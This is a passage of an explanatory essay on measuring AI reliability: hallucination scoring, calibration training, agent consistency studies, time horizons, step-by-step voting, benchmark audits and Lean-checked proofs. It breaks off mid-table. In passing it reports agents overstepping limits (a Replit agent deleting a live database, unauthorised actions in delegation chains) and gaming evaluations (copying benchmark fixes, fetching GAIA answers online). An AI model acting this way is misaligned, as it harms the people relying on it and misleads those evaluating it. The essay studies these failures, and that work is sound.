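Fable gets more questions right, but Carbon is wrong far less often. At a penalty of 3 points for an error, Fable would score about 2 per 100 questions and Carbon about 45. At a penalty of 9, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable far below zero. Fable might do better if it knew the penalty in advance. On these figures, it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the value of a right one. That would not be true for a nurse, but it could be for someone collecting ideas to check later.

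Fable's hallucination rate of 69 per cent means that when it failed to give a fully right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. A model that got 98 questions right and 2 wrong, and never abstained, would have a hallucination rate of 100 per cent.

A model with a low hallucination rate can also have limited knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but wasn't among the top three on net score. By the same arithmetic, it got at most about half of the questions right.

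In results from the first version of the test, which had different questions, the error rate changed while knowledge stayed much the same. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 56 per cent and a net score of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 55 per cent and 33. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from about 40 to 22 per cent. Later that spring, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, but its net score of 20 put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Reliability, in the sense of a high truth-ratio among the answers given, can therefore be measured separately from accuracy, and models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in it.

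### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can build the same incentives into training. The usual reward for mathematics or factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier term from the reward:

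reward = o − (q − o)²

Here o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As with forecasts, exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward. A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right expects a reward of 0.49 if it states a confidence of 70 per cent, but only 0.40 if it states 100 per cent. When the stated confidence equals p, the model's chance of being right, the expected reward is p², so finding a better answer also raises the reward. The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving a plainly wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

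On questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, Damani and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.26 and 0.10. Accuracy stayed about the same, so improving calibration doesn't have to reduce it.

This training has other drawbacks. Someone needs to know the right answers to the training questions, which rules out most open-ended requests. Calibration was also weaker on unfamiliar kinds of question, where users need it most. Someone still has to choose the confidence threshold below which the model should abstain, and a hospital would choose a different one from a quiz team.

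Developers could instead reward abstention directly by training with the threshold rule. This carries a risk early in training. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model that is right only 20 per cent of the time loses an average of 2.2 points per answer, while abstaining scores zero. Unless the model can already distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones, the quickest way to raise its score is to decline every question, and then it never gets the practice at answering that would make it more accurate.

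### How much the argument explains

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, points out that the framework behind Kalai and Vempala's original theorem has no notion of truth beyond the training text. The framework counts anything that could appear in the source of the documents as a fact. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, even if they are true. Repeating a false sentence from Wikipedia would not count as a hallucination.

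The 2025 paper partly avoids this problem by defining errors separately from the training text, but it assumes that the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues reasonably say that the mistakes in real text should lead to even more errors, so their result is best read as a minimum. The theory does not cover a popular falsehood that appears thousands of times in the text, which a model may repeat with high confidence.

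Their second claim, that tests keep hallucination going, is plausible but has less support. The experiment in *Nature* shows that a stated penalty makes a useful precaution look better, but not that developers would produce more reliable models if the main tests changed. Companies also choose their own training rewards, so they could penalise guessing however the public tests are scored. Google reduced Gemini's errors in early 2026 even though most tests still gave no credit for abstaining. But only a few months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had launched its test, which deducts a point for each error, so Google's improvement would also fit the view that developers respond to how others score their models.

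At least one prominent ranking has moved in the direction that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 per cent of the weight in the company's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations another 5 per cent. With these weights, a model that gets 60 per cent of the questions right and has a 10 per cent hallucination rate raises its score by answering one more question only if its chance of being right is above about 59 per cent. But several of the index's other tests, including a set of 1,000 difficult exam questions, still give credit only for success.

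### When a model abstains too often

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer nearly every question, but it would then be of little use. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found the lowest hallucination rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI's article offers a possible explanation. A model that knows almost nothing about a subject can easily recognise that it doesn't know the answer, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be correct.

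Wei Xing, a machine learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, made a commercial version of this objection in *The Conversation* in September 2025. He argued that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30 per cent of questions, users would soon leave for a more confident competitor. He also pointed out that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing, which is hard to justify for cheap consumer services. The precaution in the *Nature* experiment, for example, needs two answers and a comparison for each question.

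Gemini 4 Carbon gave no full answer, right or wrong, to more than a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience. Those questions are deliberately difficult, so this result is weak evidence of how often it declines in ordinary use. Xing's objection is strongest for casual questions, where a wrong answer does little harm. A hospital would have more reason to accept refusals and pay for the computing.

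The threshold rule doesn't fully reflect this difference, because it treats abstention as free. If a nurse has to phone a pharmacist whenever the model declines, each refusal costs time. Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer and c the cost of abstaining, both measured against one point for a right answer. Answering is then worthwhile when:

p > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With L at 3, the threshold is 75 per cent if abstaining loses no points and 65 per cent if it loses 0.4 points. If the pharmacist is unavailable and the patient is in severe pain, c might be much higher, and the nurse might reasonably want the model's best guess, along with its confidence.

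The number of right answers lost by abstaining depends on discrimination. Model D could decline its 40 doubtful questions and lose only 6 right answers. If model C declined 40 questions, it would have to choose them at random and would lose about 24 right answers. Sosa's eye-test patient would have given up many right answers by stopping when she felt unsure.

A model can also give part of an answer. For the woman who weighs 45 kilograms, it could say that the usual limit is 4 grams, that a light patient may need less, and that it doesn't know her limit. A test that accepts only one number would mark this wrong, but the nurse would know what to look up.

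## Repeated runs, reworded requests and long tasks

Suppose that one agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while a second agent has a 90 per cent chance of completing any task each time it tries. If you pick a task at random and run it five times, the first agent has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding every time, because that is the chance that you picked one of the nine tasks it can complete. The second has a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5). A test that runs each task only once gives both agents a score of about 90 per cent.

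Researchers use two measures to tell such agents apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A third measure, the consistency score, is (2p − 1)² for a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Researchers average all three measures over the tasks in the test.

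| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.64 |

The erratic agent is better for a programmer who can run it five times, test each result and keep one that works. An airline that uses an agent to decide on refunds should care more about pass^5, because customers with the same claim expect the same decision. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all k runs succeed, since an average measures what a system can do rather than how dependably it does it.

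### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The most detailed study of these differences is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran each task five times. They used two tests:

- GAIA has 165 questions with short, exact answers. Agents have to browse the web, run code or read files to find them.
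- τ-bench has agents deal with simulated airline customers and change bookings in a database. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26.

The team took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency covers whether the five runs have the same outcome, whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.
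- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers reword the request, change the format of the data or make some of the tools fail.
- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, based on the confidence that the agent states after finishing a task.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

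The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

This notion is broader than the engineer's definition of reliability as the probability of working as intended. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the engineer's definition can't yet be applied to agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, what range of requests an agent should expect or what conditions it should work under. They present their scores as a practical first step.

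### What the study found

The scores in this table are from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Every measure except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure on GAIA | Range over 15 agents | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9–79.2% | 79.2% | 12.9% |
| Same outcome | 0.58–0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.71–0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
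| Same order of actions | 0.53–0.79 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Similar time and cost | 0.54–0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.66–1.00 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy kept after format changes | 0.91–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.62–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.38–0.97 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 0.57–0.80 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

An outcome score of 0.84 means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 10 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.58 means about 26 per cent. Outcomes varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Agents usually took the same kinds of action on each run, but the order of those actions varied more.

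Testing an agent five times on a task makes it look slightly more consistent than it is. If an agent succeeds exactly half the time, its true score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so its measured score would be 0.2 on average. An early version of the study instead made agents look less consistent than they were. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five outcomes were not all the same. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36.

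Rewording made more difference than technical trouble. The most accurate agent on GAIA kept 88 per cent of its accuracy, so it would get about 70 per cent of the reworded questions right instead of 79 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the new versions to resemble hurried messages, with typing errors and abbreviations, but they weren't always equivalent to the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings asks about Paris, which makes the question easier. Other rewordings may have made questions harder by losing information.

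Nearly all the agents did well when tools failed, but the test was mild. The researchers made 20 per cent of tool calls fail at first. In their published pseudocode, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success, before the agent gets an error. All three retries would fail 10.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error would reach the agent on only about 2 per cent of calls. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can cope with a service that stays down.

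Newer models were generally better calibrated, but they weren't consistently better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the worst discrimination of all 15. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that accepting only the tasks with the highest stated confidence worked no better for most models than choosing tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the improvement was modest. A company therefore could not use most of these agents' stated confidence to decide which refunds a person should check.

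Safety improved most clearly. On τ-bench, the 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku followed all the rules in only 36 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5* pages. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-4o made these assessments, which may contain errors.

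### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released about four months apart, make a useful comparison. The GPT-5.5 figures are from the pages already named. The GPT-5.2 figures for τ-bench are from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page, and those for GAIA are derived from the tracker's averages.

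| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA: accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: same outcome | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench: accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: same outcome | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The GAIA results support the conclusion, because accuracy nearly doubled while outcomes varied between runs almost as much as before. The τ-bench evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy and overall reliability started from different levels. The failure rate fell by 48 per cent, from 39.7 to 20.5 per cent. Overall reliability rose by only 0.08, but that closed 42 per cent of the gap between the old score and a perfect one, so by this comparison reliability improved almost as much as accuracy.

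The study has other limits. It used one agent program for each test, and a different program might change the results. It also used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so each is worth almost 4 percentage points. The team found that some agents had been able to get GAIA's answers, for instance from copies of the test online. An agent that looks up the answers seems both accurate and consistent. Before producing the final results, the researchers blocked the routes they had found.

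Rare disasters are also hard to detect this way. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues claim that their tests could have revealed this weakness before release. That is plausible if the agent often ignored such instructions. But if it ignored them only once in 1,000 runs, five runs of a task would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the weakness.

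### Consistent failure

Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions of reliability as independent of capability. A model that always fails has a perfect consistency score. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, Claude 3 Haiku, had an outcome consistency score of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent. It was consistent mostly because it kept failing the same tasks.

But an agent's accuracy limits how low its consistency score can be. If its accuracy is a, its true consistency score is at least (2a − 1)², the score it would have if it had the same chance of success on every task. This minimum is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.55 at 12.9 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent.

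If an agent were equally likely to succeed at every task, two runs of the most accurate agent on GAIA would disagree 33 per cent of the time, and two runs of Claude 3 Haiku 22 per cent of the time. The actual rate was about 10 per cent for each agent. The most accurate agent was therefore more consistent than Claude 3 Haiku once accuracy is taken into account, although their consistency scores are the same.

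Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder tests as models improve. Measuring reliability separately is therefore still useful, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, as the steady and erratic agents do.

This is a good reply, but the difference matters less as accuracy rises. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, even an erratic agent would succeed five times in a row on 99.5 per cent of tasks. The accuracy at which people can ignore the difference depends on how many times they use the agent and how serious a failure would be. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with unpredictable failures on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable working alone.

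They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A person who wants ideas for a story would not want the same five every time.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

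chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person takes to do the task, and the agent may be much faster or slower.

In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The shorter figure is often more relevant because few employers would give a five-hour job to someone who fails half the time, though even a one-in-five failure rate is high.

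A 50 per cent horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. An agent with a five-hour horizon might complete half of the five-hour tasks every time and never complete the rest, or it might complete each task on half of its attempts.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. This is the formula engineers use for a pump that doesn't age. If h is again the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

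chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps, all of which have to succeed. The 80 per cent horizon should then be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, because log(0.8)/log(0.5) is 0.32. By the same calculation, the 90 per cent horizon should be about a seventh of it and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth.

The model works fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Sonnet's 50 per cent horizon was about an hour, so the model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured about 15. The model does much worse for Opus 4.5, predicting an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes when METR measured 27. For 27-minute tasks, it predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail about 6 per cent of the time, but the failure rate on METR's curve is 20 per cent.

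Some of the mismatch could be measurement error. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, the constant-rate model would predict an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27 minutes.

Alternatively, the failure rate may be constant within each task but differ between tasks. Suppose that Opus 4.5 handles 40 per cent of tasks badly, with a 50 per cent horizon of 30 minutes, and has a 50 per cent horizon of 1,000 minutes on the rest. It would then complete 80 per cent of all 27-minute tasks and 49 per cent of all tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes, almost exactly as METR found. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that tasks divide this way. But if they do, the practical advice is to find out which kind a task is, not just to keep tasks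 short.

Neither curve is reliable at very high success rates. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes, while the curve that passes through METR's two figures gives about 7 seconds. METR's tasks can't show which is more accurate, because telling a 1 per cent failure rate from a 2 per cent one would take hundreds of attempts at short tasks.

The newest measurements have a different problem, as METR warns that its current tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks in January 2026 and raised the estimated 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes. In March METR corrected its modelling, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, it could say only that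 the horizon was at least 16 hours. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. These results are good evidence that agents can do much longer tasks than they could a year earlier, but they don't show how much longer.

### Splitting the work and voting

If agents fail because long tasks have many steps, developers can try to make each step more reliable. Meyerson and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575, and MAKER completed all of them without an error.

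MAKER makes a separate request to a language model for each move. The request contains the current position and the instructions for choosing a move, but not the long history of earlier moves, which could lead the model into errors. MAKER collects several answers and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of any other. It discards answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these faults suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong and that the move may be wrong too.

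Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is therefore:

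1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 99.8 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right depends on the lead that the system requires:

| Lead required | Chance of no errors in the whole task |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 99.2% |

A small increase in the number of votes is enough because each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 500 times less likely. This calculation assumes that the model's errors on a given move are independent and that no move is especially hard. If the model were wrong 60 per cent of the time on just ten of the million moves, its average accuracy would hardly change, but with a required lead of three votes, its chance of getting all ten right would be less than one in a million. Voting can correct mistakes that vary from run to run, but not those the model makes consistently.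 MAKER's success is evidence that no such moves remained in this puzzle.

Few tasks suit this method as well as the Tower of Hanoi. Someone has to be able to divide the task into small steps beforehand, and in MAKER's case the researchers supplied the method for solving the puzzle. Each step needs a definite answer, so that the system can count matching votes. The information needed for the next step has to fit into a short description. The system also has to vote before it acts, because some actions, such as making a payment, may be impossible to undo.

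Copying the daily dose of each medicine from 10,000 patient records could meet these conditions, if the records are clear. Calculating an airline refund could too, once someone has established what the customer bought. Deciding how to investigate a research question would not, because nobody can list the small steps beforehand. This is where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested went wrong.

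Dividing work among agents can also create new failures. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents delegated work down a chain of command. In some of these hierarchies, longer chains led to more unauthorised actions even as the agents completed more tasks. Voting on each small step might not catch these actions, because each step may look reasonable when the agent taking it doesn't know what the others were told.

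## Checking what a model produces

Voting can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time, but a checker may catch it. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test, a proof-checking program, a second model or a person. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers other than 1 and 8,051 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. It doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. For a similar reason, Popper could welcome bold guesses as long as strict tests followed.

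### How much a checker helps

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are right. A checker accepts 95 per cent of the right outputs and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so it accepts 665 right outputs and 60 wrong ones. About 92 per cent of the accepted outputs are right, but the checker has also rejected 35 right ones.

The formula for true findings gives the same result, but the calculation is shorter with odds, meaning the number of right outputs for each wrong one:

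odds after checking = odds before × (share of right outputs accepted / share of wrong outputs accepted)

In this example the odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.95/0.20, or about 11 right outputs for each wrong one. A second checker that is equally good and makes independent mistakes multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 53 to 1, so 98 per cent of the accepted outputs are right. But checkers, like pumps, can have common-cause failures. If the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, it accepts the same 60 wrong outputs, and the share of accepted outputs that are right stays at about 92 per cent.

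Whether a checker can make up for a poor producer depends mostly on how many wrong outputs it lets through. Both checkers in this table accept 95 per cent of right outputs:

| Outputs right before checking | Accepted outputs right, if the checker accepts 20% of wrong ones | Accepted outputs right, if it accepts 0.1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 35% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 91% |

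With the strict checker, even a model that is right once in 100 attempts becomes a fairly good source, but it has to produce about 95 outputs for each one that the checker accepts.

Letting a model retry until a checker accepts its answer is risky if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. If the model can't solve the problem and each wrong answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being accepted, the checker has an 89 per cent chance of accepting at least one of ten. Developers who use a checker's verdicts as a training reward run the same risk on a larger scale, because they reward whatever the checker accepts.

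### Running tests

Programmers check code by running it on cases where they know what should happen. Code that passes may still fail on other cases, as most of the 27 student programs did after passing 200 tests each. The tests can also be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 problems that programmers had already solved in open-source projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must pass hidden tests, which the projects' programmers mostly wrote to go with the original fix.

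OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4 per cent of those audited), which means at least 16 per cent of the full set is faulty.

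Most of the faulty tests were too strict. In one case the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

A model could still pass some of these tests by reproducing the original fix from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its chain of thought included the name of a required setting, memorized from the software's later release notes. Passing that test was therefore evidence of memorization rather than skill in fixing bugs.

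OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Of the flagged tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

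Some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in only 4.1 per cent. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent of tasks were broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, memory or lucky guesses about unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

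A copied fix may be perfectly good code, and someone who only wants the bug fixed can accept it, but it is poor evidence that the model can fix a bug nobody has fixed before. For everyday use, lenient tests are the greater danger because they make bad work look verified, whereas strict tests reject some good work.

### Proof that a computer can check

A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose such proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in mathematics. A model can make thousands of bad attempts without harm if Lean rejects them all.

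Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that 2 − 5 is 0. It will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative when a and b are natural numbers. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would think Lean had confirmed something false. To catch such a mismatch, someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

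Checking a result with Lean is usually much less work than reading its proof. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model wrote a Lean proof for each. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and still find out whether the results are true. But Lean doesn't check anything else, including citations. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

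OpenAI's next release was much larger and only partly formalised. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, although other accounts credit outside experts.

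About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

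Nobody yet knows what share of the unformalised manuscripts is right, but an earlier trial gives a rough idea of how such proofs can turn out. In February 2026 OpenAI had an internal model attempt ten research-level problems set by experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether proofs of such problems are correct without expert review. After experts commented, the company thought at least five of the ten proofs were likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* notes that one proof OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

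The two releases aren't directly comparable, because the October model was newer and OpenAI published only that model's successes. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Mathematicians would then have a better idea of how often the model's attempts are right before they check one. For much the same reason, readers of a drug trial need to know about the outcomes that didn't improve.

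### A correct proof of something slightly different

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the accompanying paper may be wrong. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found they didn't match.

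In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

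This can easily happen because a model typically rewrites its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process requires the code to follow the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. In another step, the paper and the Lean version reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

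The mismatch therefore gives little reason to doubt the theorem. It matters more to mathematicians who want to use the paper's intermediate results, because Lean may have confirmed only weaker versions of them. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare one paper with its code, as the group did with help from GPT-6 Astra.

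### Asking a model to judge

Most answers come with neither tests nor a formal proof, so developers often ask a second model, or the same one again, to judge them. This can help because recognising a fact is often easier than recalling it, for people as well as models.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of old basketball games, then showed it true and false scores to accept or reject. For games from around 2013, it stated the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted 80 per cent of true scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these scores and Alice is right. If the model judges each claim independently, it will accept only Alice's score 70 per cent of the time and only Bob's about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

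These figures would make GPT 5.4 a better checker than the one in the first example, because it multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.12, or 6.7. But the researchers made the false scores by changing the true ones by up to ten points. A model may be less likely to reject its own wrong answers, because whatever led it to produce them may also lead it to accept them.

To find out where the gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues trained eight smaller models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to state it more than their ability to verify it. After being retrained with a new answer, the models stated the new one but accepted both the old and the new as correct. If the daily limit for paracetamol changed, a retrained model might state the new limit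 correctly and still approve a prescription based on the old one.

Some models also accept statements too readily. The team tested GPT 5.4 mini on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. With more reasoning effort, it accepted 91 per cent of true statements instead of 71 per cent, but it rejected only 43 per cent of false ones instead of 54 per cent. In the first example, where 70 per cent of outputs are right, a checker that accepts 91 per cent of right outputs and 57 per cent of wrong ones would raise that share to only 79 per cent among the outputs it accepts. Lottery numbers make these averages look worse, since models have learned very few of them, but people are most likely to want a second opinion on subjects about which a model has learned little.

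Using a model from a different company helps less than one might hope. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and counted how often both accepted the same false statement:

| Subject | Both models accepted the false statement | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
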